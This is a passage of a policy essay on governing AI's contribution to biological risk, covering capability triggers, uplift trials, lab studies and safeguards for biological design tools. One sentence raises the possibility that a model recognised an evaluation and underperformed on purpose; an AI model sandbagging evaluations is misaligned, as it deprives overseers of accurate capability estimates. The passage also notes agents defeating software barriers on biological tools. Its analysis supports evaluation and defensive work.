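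A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the testing institute misses it. If the developer may publish after 30 days regardless, an understaffed institute or an uncooperative developer can make the trigger ineffective by being slow. If the weights stay private until the institute decides, a small research group could wait indefinitely for a harmless model. A compromise would be to allow managed access after 30 days but delay an open release until the assessment is complete. Most scientists could then start work, and the developer could still withdraw the model if the result was bad.

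Someone also has to be responsible for each step as long as the plan lasts. Three months after the Academies' report came out, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. A recommendation to a particular office can easily be forgotten when the office changes, whereas a duty written into law would pass to the office's successor.

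Experts seem to support if-then triggers in principle. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop that RAND held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris. The roughly 25 participants, from government, industry and research, strongly supported tying concrete triggers to responses chosen in advance. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) similarly argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. However, people who support triggers in general may still disagree about which test result should stop a release.

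There may still be time to agree on a trigger. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reported in August that, according to a RAND lead author, most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Agreement should be easier now, while few developers would be affected, than after a popular model has reached the trigger and its developer has a product to defend.

The most direct response, a rule against release, would achieve very little for the eight open-source tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red, because they are already public. Adding safeguards would not help much either, because users can keep the old versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study that found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological tools. If tests confirmed that one of the eight was dangerous, a government could still discourage people from building more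 capable versions, but it would have to rely mainly on checks at DNA suppliers and on better defences against disease.

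## Why pathogen-relevant capability is hard to measure against a threshold

A biological threshold is easier to write than to apply, partly because an if-then trigger needs a test that can show whether a model has reached the stated capability. When Anterola and colleagues tried in July 2026 to convert the companies' capability thresholds into expected harm, they found a usable test for cyberattacks but none for biology.

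### Attacks that have not happened

The cyber test is a simulated corporate network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. The first models to complete all 32 came out in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed them in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model whose completion rate on a fixed computing budget is clearly above zero.

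They also estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to the public without restrictions, would add about $68 billion a year in expected damage. They compared this with a $1 billion threshold taken from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. To get below it, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The inputs are uncertain, but the expected damage from public access would exceed $1 billion even if worldwide cyber damage were only a fifth of their central estimate. Breach reports and insurance claims could improve the assumptions.

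Biological risk cannot be estimated from attack data the way cyber risk can. There have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, nobody has observed one succeed from start to finish, and the death toll is hypothetical. A wrong estimate of biological risk could therefore go uncorrected indefinitely, whereas data will eventually reveal errors in estimates of cyber risk.

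A record with no attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The hypothetical example earlier had a baseline of one successful attack every 5,000 years. At that rate, a 50-year period would have a 99% chance of containing no attack. If the true rate were one every 50 years, a hundred times higher, that chance would still be 36%. Fifty years of data can barely distinguish these two rates, and certainly could not show that a model had raised the rate by half.

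The usual substitute is structured expert judgement, in which specialists estimate each stage of an attack and revise their answers after seeing other people's. Anterola and colleagues think biology will have to rely on this. The experts can give ranges to show their uncertainty, but nobody can check their estimates against outcomes. Experts can also disagree widely, as they did when their estimates of laboratory pandemic risk differed by a factor of at least 3 million.

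Attempts at misuse are becoming slightly easier to see. Anthropic has reported on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO, an American broadcaster, says the findings include unnamed actors who tried to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Their intent remains unclear. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes a commentator who did not know whether the research in one case, involving a military institution, was meant for a weapon. Developers of downloadable sequence models have even less information about how their models are misused.

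### When one hard stage is not enough protection

As with a cyberattack, the overall chance that a biological attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage. Anterola and colleagues point out that current AI help is concentrated in stages that are mostly about information. If the physical stages remain very hard, even excellent information may leave the whole attack unlikely to succeed. The stages and numbers here are invented:

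| Situation | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Stage D | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 60% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 6 in 100,000 |
| Model helps with A | 90% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 9 in 100,000 |
| Help at every stage | 90% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 72 in 100,000 |

A model that helps only with stage A might get an excellent score on any test of that stage, but it raises the overall chance of success by only half. Attackers already had a 60% chance of completing stage A without help, so even a model that helped perfectly with that stage could not raise the overall chance by more than two-thirds.

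This is less reassuring if stage A was hard without AI. If its unaided chance of success had been 10%, raising it to 90% would have multiplied the overall chance by nine, from 1 to 9 in 100,000. The other stages keep the overall chance small without reducing the ninefold increase, and even a small chance of a pandemic can exceed a limit on expected harm. Assessors therefore need to know how hard each stage was before AI, which nobody has measured well.

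The protection also weakens when someone gets help with several stages at once. In the last row, the chances at B, C and D double, and the overall chance is 12 times the original. Anterola and colleagues cite early systems that connect AI agents to smart glasses and robots to assist people during laboratory work. They call the protection from physical barriers "a monitored, time-limited assumption".

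Alternative routes also raise an attacker's overall chance of success. If stage C can be passed in three independent ways, each with a 5% chance of working, an attacker who can try them all has about a 14% chance of passing it. Multiplying average chances across stages can also underestimate the risk when attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attacker in ten has a 50% chance at each of two stages, and the rest have no chance at either. The average chance is 5% per stage, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25%, but the true figure is 2.5% because the same people pass both stages. Anterola and colleagues address this by treating each skill level separately, which requires more estimates from experts.

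Under one suggested design, a future biological threshold would take effect when simulations put the overall uplift above a ratio chosen in advance, perhaps two, but only if the uplift came from the hardest stages. The estimates for those stages do not yet exist.

### Exams, plans and protocols

Much of the published testing consists of questions put to general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a mid-2025 review of eight companies, found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the hardest sets is a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Specialists average 22% on it in their own areas. Anthropic reported 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's testing,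 gives 57% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI considers a poor score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but finds a high score hard to interpret because exam questions leave out many of the complications of real work.

Planning exercises get closer to real use by involving people. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND study that used language models from summer 2023. Fifteen teams of three researchers spent seven weeks planning imaginary attacks. Experts rated each plan's biology and logistics from 1 to 9 and combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, so a plan rated 9 for one and 1 for the other would score 3 rather than 5. Plans from teams with a language model were not significantly more viable than those from teams with only the internet.

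Only four of the 15 teams worked without a model, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between team members probably affected the results much more than access to a model. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the findings as conclusive. The study suggests that two early models did not transform attack planning, but it provides little evidence about today's models and none about whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

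Anthropic's virology trials used a narrower task, in which experts with PhD-level training wrote a detailed laboratory protocol, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic argues that this comparison is necessary because the internet is the most accessible alternative to AI. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as their control group, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal.

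The two ratios may not show a real increase. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days rather than two, and Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The difference could be chance, or the model could have recognised the test and underperformed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports groups of only 8 to 10 in a separate Anthropic trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. It lists no uplift trials by six other developers, including OpenAI, which had run one on GPT-4 in 2024.

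A ratio is also an awkward threshold because it depends on how well the control group does. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 0.668, which implies about 0.34 for the control group. If the maximum score is 1, no model could have achieved a ratio of 3. If extra time had raised the control group's score to 0.5, no model could have exceeded 2. Epoch AI noticed a similar problem in the acquisition-planning trial, where the threshold for significant extra risk was five times a baseline of 25%. A group would have to score 125% to reach that threshold, and Anthropic had not stated the maximum score.

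Doubling a protocol's score does not necessarily double its chance of success, because even one critical failure would, according to Anthropic, probably make it unworkable. Protocols written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, so a participant could score much higher with Claude and still fail. *RSP Evaluations* reports that the average fell to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, below the 4.5 that Anthropic had named as a second warning signal in the Opus 4.5 trial, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The trials are useful for tracking whether Claude improves experts' written work, but Anthropic cautions that this may correlate poorly with laboratory results.

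### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks.

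Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the set (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. The result is strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not make most novices competent within eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models were no help at all. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

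Other measures were more favourable to the models. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked and completed one of the core tasks about six days sooner. In an analysis of all five tasks, added afterwards, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase is unlikely.

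A trial would need to be much larger to settle whether a model meets a strict threshold. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The threshold in the earlier invented example allowed a rise of at most a tenth in an attacker's chance of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 7.3% would take more than 20,000 people in each group.

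Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much models help novices, who often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Participants who used the models more did not do better on the task where the researchers could check. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching.

The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because the researchers provided a laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, or more skill in using AI. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The result is also getting old. According to the New York Times, Anthropic said its 2025 tests showed that older models could not meaningfully assist dangerous biological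 research, but that current models are better at complex scientific work.

Epoch AI suggests repeating laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because running one for every new model would be expensive. Tracking intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, gets more information from each participant than counting only complete successes. Both practices would improve the evidence on general-purpose models. None of the trials by Hong and colleagues, RAND or Anthropic tested a specialised biological model.

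### The gap in testing biological models

Aharony finds less published work that directly measures security-relevant capabilities for biological models than for general-purpose ones, and suspects there is little classified work either. Few people have the right skills, and most of them are still in training or have well-paid jobs in industry. Aharony is unsure how large the gap is. One experiment might show that it hardly matters, a few researchers might close it within a year, or it might require a new subfield.

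Some company tests include biological tools. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 six computational tasks, along with software that predicts protein shapes and the effects of mutations. The model reached the lower of two thresholds on three of the tasks. But the published results are for Claude and the software together, so they do not show how much risk the biological tools add.

Because all living things are related, a model trained without data on pathogens may still be able to make predictions about them. Aharony considers the extent of this ability an open question. Withholding a small amount of viral data could reduce risk while leaving most research unaffected if the ability is limited, but would achieve little if it is extensive. Researchers could investigate this safely by training two versions of a model, one with data on a group of harmless organisms and one without, and comparing their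 predictions for that group.

Fine-tuning also limits what a test can establish. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) warns that fine-tuning may partly restore filtered capabilities. Even if assessors fine-tune the model themselves, someone with better data or more time might get further, so a negative result applies only to the effort the assessors put in. Test results for agents also depend on the resources the agents are given. MCNAIR estimates that human participants in one of Anthropic's sequence-design tests had 2 to 10 times the resources of Claude Mythos 5.1, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

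The Forum also wants assessors to test agents and biological tools together, but testing every combination is impractical. Five agents and the 57 tools scored in the Global Risk Index would make 285 pairs, or almost 8,000 combinations if each agent used two tools at once. A standard could require tests with the strongest available agent and a few tools of each kind, and repeat them when a much better agent appears. This would miss some combinations but would be feasible.

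Even a well-chosen computer test cannot prove that a design works. The decisive test of whether a model can design a dangerous pathogen would be to make one, but doing so could cause the disaster that the threshold is meant to prevent. It could also be a crime or breach the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Assessors therefore have to use harmless substitutes, such as the AI-designed phages, but these don't show how much harder the same task would be for a virus that infects people.

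Anthropic has used another substitute, a set of SecureBio questions about creative ways to engineer harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52%, while biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset. Anthropic expects a model that does badly on these questions to be unable to help with creative weapons development, but says it is unclear what score should count as a pass. It does not treat the test as strong evidence that a model is below its higher threshold. Harmless substitutes are therefore much more useful for clearing weak models than for deciding whether a strong one is dangerous.

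### A public threshold or a secret one

Publishing a precise threshold for dangerous capabilities can create an information hazard, as can publishing a list of risky tools or datasets. Keeping the threshold secret avoids this, but then outsiders cannot judge whether it is sensible or whether the developer applied it honestly.

Epoch AI found that companies revealed so little about many of their biological tests that outsiders largely had to take the results on trust. Some of this secrecy is justified, but companies also left out details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores. They may also have an incentive to test too little, since finding a dangerous capability creates extra work.

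Anthropic's nuclear testing is much more secretive. The company has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 and does not publish the results. To protect sensitive information, the agency gives even Anthropic only general metrics and guidance. Keeping the details with a public agency that has no AI product to sell is better than leaving them with the developer, but the public still cannot check the conclusion.

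An outside reviewer could also see the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. METR (2026) did this for a section of an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates research, and included an appendix explaining the process. MCNAIR found that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological capabilities, and it recommends a similar arrangement for biology. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, who depends on the company for access unless the law guarantees it.

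A biological standard could publish the harms it covers, the baseline, the type of user, the test's known error rates and the name of the assessor, and keep only the test questions and detailed results confidential. Keeping the questions secret would also prevent developers from training their models on them. A university group might be told only whether its model may go ahead, needs more review or should stay private. The assessor would have to limit resubmissions, because someone could work out where the threshold lies by submitting many slightly different models.

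### The sceptical case and the precautionary case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that the available evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. It reviews four studies in which people used language models. The only one that reported a potential for large uplift had no internet-only comparison group. RAND's study and OpenAI's study of 100 participants both had such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift", but without enough detail to judge whether it was significant.

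Peppin and colleagues also argued that obtaining information is only an early part of any attack, and that researchers should study the whole process, including materials, skills and facilities. They thought biological tools still had obvious shortcomings; for example, AlphaFold's predicted protein structures were less useful than laboratory measurements for some drug-discovery software. They expected progress to be slow and uneven because good biological data are expensive and often private. They still wrote that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible", and recommended concentrating on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models.

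Their criticism of the methods has held up well. Hong and colleagues found a gap between benchmarks and laboratory work, as one would expect from that criticism. But small studies that find no significant effect are weak evidence that there is none, and the evidence on biological tools predates both the AI-designed phages and agents that can operate the tools for a novice.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". Their evidence consists of examples of models giving guidance. Anterola and colleagues take the work seriously but note that it does not demonstrate a complete weapon.

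The precautionary case does not depend on Brent and McKelvey being right. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that governments should build the capacity to test models before a dangerous one appears. A cyber model can act directly on software, but biological harm requires physical work, so SecureBio expects the danger to emerge gradually, without a single clear threshold. Officials could easily miss it, or overreact when they notice it.

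SecureBio cites the US government's treatment of Claude Fable in June 2026 as an example of a poor response. Officials raised concerns about the model's safeguards through informal channels, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the government later lifted the restrictions. SecureBio wants independent evaluators to have proper access to models, and standard tests whose scores are comparable across developers. It also proposes requiring biological testing of any model the government buys, and legal protection for developers who submit to testing and fix the problems found.

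The article's evidence that capabilities are rising is less convincing. SecureBio combines several benchmarks into a Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen over successive generations of models, although some newer models score lower because they refuse risky questions. A reader commenting on the article asked how anyone could show that a model with a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, which is a good question given Hong and colleagues' results. SecureBio also develops such tests, so it has an interest in governments requiring them, just as several of Peppin's co-authors worked for AI companies with an interest in lighter rules.

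Both sides want better tests, and work on them can proceed before the dispute is settled. If the sceptics are right, good tests are the best way to show it and avoid needless restrictions. The two sides disagree more about what to do until those tests exist. Epoch AI thought the tests available in mid-2025 did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but it still largely supported Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the tests could not rule this out. The same uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution when a developer plans to release a biological model for download and there is a plausible route from the model to a pandemic. Many biological tools have no such route, and for those the sceptics' case is stronger.

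## Security features a standard could require

A developer whose model could plausibly contribute to a pandemic could keep it private, but will more often want to release it with safeguards. Few biological models have any. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the 1,196 models in its catalogue, and over half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose models. Among the other models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Epoch AI's percentages suggest that about 11 of these used safety techniques after the main training, six left out dangerous data, and only one screened requests or outputs. The low share is not alarming in itself, because many tools are harmless and need no safeguards. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work.

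### Leaving out sensitive data

The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of its training data. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), they also made sure the model would not give useful answers about those pathogens. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update published a year later, reports that the exclusion made the model worse at predictions about human viruses, and that the sequences it generated for proteins of dangerous viruses were "effectively random". These results are good evidence about the model as published, but later research described by Chan and colleagues found that leaving data out does not reliably remove the capability.

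Excluding data creates no paperwork for users, but it gives people who study the excluded organisms, including vaccine researchers, a worse tool. How much worse depends on how broadly the developer filters. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a test of three keyword filters on a collection of coronavirus research. The mildest removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the strictest 70.40%. Those records were text for language models, and genomes are easier to sort by organism. Still, a standard that only required developers to "remove sensitive data" would allow any of these results.

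Other developers can also still use data that one developer excludes. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models trained partly on sequences from human pathogens. The developers judged these models much less risky than Evo because they produce numerical summaries for analysis, not new sequences. That judgment may be right, but nobody outside the project had to agree with it. Controls on the data would affect every developer, and Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists have called for them. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, considers filtering much less effective than such controls, especially if the weights are open.

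### Managed access

The most detailed plan for managed access comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort tools into four risk levels and set different conditions for downloading a model and for using it through a hosted interface, which keeps the model on the operator's computers:

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted interface |
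|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

An "identifiable, legitimate" user passes an automated check of an email address or phone number and shows an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Users who need a reason for access must also pass a stricter identity check, such as a video call, and show some link to the scientific community. For access tied to a specific project, the operator checks documents such as a grant. The conditions are looser for a hosted interface because the operator can monitor use and end a user's access. Carter and Butchello's example of a level 2 tool is a broad biological foundation model with no laboratory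 validation, so even that model's weights would not be available to everyone.

These checks mostly slow people with unusual credentials. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about researchers at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, and one pointed out that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans managed access for its AI system and wants to define objective criteria in advance so that responsible users anywhere can qualify. OpenAI's criteria for GPT-Rosalind are demanding. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit use to approved people in secure environments. The model was available only in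 the US at first, and OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026.

Developers also have to pay for servers, lawyers and staff. Rivera thinks the academic groups that build most of these tools could not afford this. Rivera also argues that managed access is probably not appropriate for current tools, because security experts have not specified which threats developers should guard against. Carter and Butchello propose that funders pay for shared platforms, which would solve much of the cost problem. They also argue that a hosted tool can reach more people than a downloadable one, because users don't need powerful computers or much programming skill.

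The evidence that managed access prevents misuse is mostly precedent. Scientists already register to use some databases of human and viral genomes, which shows that the system is workable but not how many hostile users it would stop. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them hostile, and the checks refuse 90% of hostile applicants and 2% of legitimate ones. They would turn away nine hostile people and about 200 scientists. The remaining hostile user might be caught later on a hosted system, but someone who has downloaded the model can copy it for others. Even if the checks refused 99% of hostile applicants, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one of the ten got a copy. A strict standard for downloads therefore has to consider the number of applicants as well as the error rate.

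Identity checks also do little against insiders, who already have the right job and affiliation.

### Protecting the weights

Managed access fails if someone steals the weights or an approved user passes them on. A licence can forbid sharing, and Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature rather than a click for risky tools, but licences mainly restrain honest people. They also suggest letting approved users work with the weights on a protected system that stops them from exporting the model.

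Requiring users to run a model on the operator's computers slows ordinary research. Users have to work with the operator's software, and a drug company may not want to put confidential sequences on computers it doesn't control. Universities would find such a system hard to run. Staff at US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers and procedures to run one, but scientists in other countries may be reluctant to depend on a US government platform.

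Researchers have also tried to make weights harder to misuse after release. Chan and colleagues describe "weight locking", which is meant to hinder retraining for restricted purposes. It worked only partly in tests, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other safeguards.

### Screening requests and outputs

Screening has to be done by software around a sequence model because the model itself cannot refuse a request. This software can compare inputs and outputs with known hazards and block a match or send it to a person for review. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, an earlier NTI paper by Carter and Wheeler, recommends pilot projects on such screening, along with signed records of how a design was made and the removal of virus and toxin data from training. The web version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 blocks predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein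 Set Transformer*. This is unusual, since Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes such screening as common for language models but only theoretical for biological tools.

Experts disagree about how well filters for biological design tools could work. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) includes them among seven priorities chosen for their expected feasibility and impact. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that screening is fundamentally unsuited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. They propose relying on three levels of customer checks, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. Their objection is strongest for novel designs. A filter can still catch requests about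 known pathogens, which is useful if the operator does not treat the absence of a flag as proof of safety.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a prototype that combines screening, signed design records and tiered access. The prototype shows that developers can build NTI's proposed guardrails, but it has no working authority to verify users, and according to the paper, new ways of disguising a design remain a problem.

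AI agents make screening harder because it may be unclear who or what is using a tool. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested software barriers meant to keep agents out and found them ineffective against current agents.

A filter's false alarms would most affect virologists and vaccine designers, whose legitimate requests look most like dangerous ones. Any test of a filter should therefore count false alarms as well as missed threats. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that does this for general-purpose models. A version for sequence models would need sequences instead of questions.

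### Logs and audit trails

An operator can log who used a model and what it produced so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Even a simple count of requests may reveal unusual use. Chan and colleagues point out that the usefulness of logs is limited by the process for examining them.

An ordinary log covers only one tool and can be edited. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a RAND proposal from June, proposes a record that follows a design from one tool to the next and reveals tampering. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a changed entry would no longer match the code in the next one. Entries would be signed with a key tied to a particular computer, and a shared log would allow additions but not deletions. A company that receives an order for DNA could then check where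 the design came from.

The technical parts are mature and in use in other fields. Berke and colleagues see bigger obstacles in the lack of anyone governing the shared system, the uneven burden on researchers, and the shortage of institutions with staff to review the records. They recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology, and letting DNA suppliers test the idea with voluntary submissions.

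An intact audit trail proves that nobody changed the record, but not that the design is harmless or that the user meant well. Anyone who ran an open tool without the logging software would have no trail. Suppliers who treated a missing trail as suspicious would put pressure on researchers with older tools or little technical support, but if suppliers ignored missing trails, an attacker could leave the trail out. Suppliers could reasonably compromise by asking for a trail only when an order already raises concern, and by accepting other evidence from users who don't have one.

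### Reporting incidents

A safeguard that fails at one company may fail the same way at another. A standard could require developers to report serious failures confidentially to a public body, which would warn others. It could also require a way to withdraw a hosted model quickly. Legitimate researchers would hardly notice these requirements. However, developers might report as little as possible for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Dettman and colleagues also favour bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses.

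*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) notes that cybersecurity has established practices for disclosing and fixing flaws, while biology has only fragments of them. In biology, a report of a flaw might have to reach developers, DNA suppliers and public-health laboratories without revealing it to attackers.

### Checks on DNA orders

DNA suppliers can check customers and sequences before making the DNA. Unlike safeguards on a model, these checks still work when the designer used an open model or no AI at all. They mainly slow people who order sequences related to pathogens. Carter and Butchello report that suppliers often ask these customers for signed approval from a biosafety officer, which goes further than NTI's checks for even the riskiest models.

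Screening has better evidence behind it than most of the other safeguards, because researchers have tested and improved it. A study cited by Chan and colleagues found that screening software did not reliably detect some AI-designed proteins, and that updates substantially improved detection. Companies will have to repeat such tests as design tools improve. Rivera recommends regular voluntary stress tests of both sequence and customer checks, and more research on predicting what an unfamiliar protein does.

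A standard for model developers cannot directly control DNA suppliers, but it could require developers to help them. For example, a developer could give screening companies early access to a model or attach information about a design's intended function. NTI has developed a metadata standard for this information.

### Having a feature and reaching a result

A standard can require a developer to have a safeguard or to show that it achieves something. The table gives possible wording for both, with invented numbers:

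| Safeguard | Requirement to have the feature | Requirement to reach a result |
|---|---|---|
| Data exclusion | Remove all sequences on a confidential list | The model, and versions modified by assessors, do no better on confidential tasks than a named older tool |
| Managed access | Check every user's identity and affiliation | Admit at most 1% of false test applicants and refuse at most 2% of genuine ones |
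| Weight protection | Encrypt the weights and limit staff access | A hired team fails to copy a dummy file within 30 days |
| Screening | Screen all requests and outputs | Block at least 95% of hidden dangerous test cases and at most 2% of harmless ones |
| Audit trails | Keep signed records for five years | Detect every record that the auditor has altered |
| Incident reporting | Appoint someone to handle reports | Report a simulated incident within 72 hours |
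| Help with DNA checks | Give screening companies access before release | Updated screening detects at least 95% of a confidential test set made with the model |

Feature requirements are easy to check and tell a small laboratory exactly what to do, but a developer could satisfy them with an identity check that admits everyone. Result requirements prevent this and let developers find cheaper methods, but they need much more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly admits no more than 1% of false applicants, an auditor would have to test it with about 300, and the system would have to refuse them all. If it admitted only one, the auditor would need about 470 in total. A university could not afford this for each model, which is another reason to use shared platforms that an auditor can test once for many models. The result would also apply only to the kinds of false applicant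 tested, and a determined attacker may be more convincing.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes ways to measure how well safeguards on general-purpose models work, including shared benchmarks, error rates on harmless requests, and how easily someone can bypass the safeguards. It also calls for separate results for each major form of deployment, because a company may sell the same model with different safeguards. NTI (2026) points out that changing a model's "reasoning effort" setting can change its score, and that companies do not always report the setting. An auditor's certificate should therefore name the exact version, settings and access rules it covers.

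Requiring specific security features is probably enough for low-risk tools. Models that could contribute to a pandemic should also have to meet requirements for how well those features work, because an ineffective safeguard could allow much more harm.

### What a safety case would add

A safety case has to connect the test results to the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, because passing every test in the table would not show this on its own. In the invented example used earlier, safeguards had to cut attackers' effective access by 80%. Suppose identity checks stop 60% of attackers, and screening blocks half the effective use by those who get through. If the two work independently, 20% of the original access remains and the model just meets the target.

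However, people who get past an identity check may also be better at getting past a filter. If screening blocks only 20% of their use, 32% of the original access remains and the model fails, even though both safeguards' test results on ordinary attackers are unchanged. In a safety case, the developer would have to state and defend the assumption that the two safeguards are independent. The developer would also have to address routes around both safeguards, such as theft of the weights, and identify developments that would make the argument out of date, such as a much better AI agent.

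A developer can write a persuasive document about a weak system, so an independent reviewer should try to refute it. As a simpler aid, GovAI suggests combining results into "safeguard levels" that indicate whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. A regulator could publish a standard safety case for a certain type of hosted model, so that a small group would only have to show that the case applies to its model.

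### Open weights

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer's control of the model, so they stop working once the weights are public. Data exclusion still applies after release, but other people can modify the model. Checks on DNA orders also continue, but they guard against misuse of any model and are not a reason to ignore the risk a particular model adds.

Nobody can undo an open release, so assessors have to judge the residual risk over the whole time people might use the model, including in versions that others may modify. In the invented example, the model added 10 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 2 with them. An open release should count as adding at least 10 a year, even if the published version includes every safeguard. Trump and colleagues say evaluations should also allow for plausible gains from additional biological data. This allowance could become an excuse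 to block any release, because someone can always imagine a better modification. A standard could limit the allowance by specifying the budget, skills and data that assessors should assume, and adding a margin for future improvements.

The case for openness is strong for most models. Other scientists can check an open model's results, adapt it and keep using it if the developer loses interest or funding. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) says the team released the model's weights, code and data to speed up research. Arc Institute reports more than 100,000 downloads of Evo 2 models from one site in about a year. One group used Evo 2 to build a compact version for studying how DNA folds, cutting the time and memory needed for some tasks by a factor of 500. A basic hosted interface might not have allowed that work. Many journals and funders also expect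 scientists to share their tools, and Rivera warns that managed access would hinder people who want to improve those tools.

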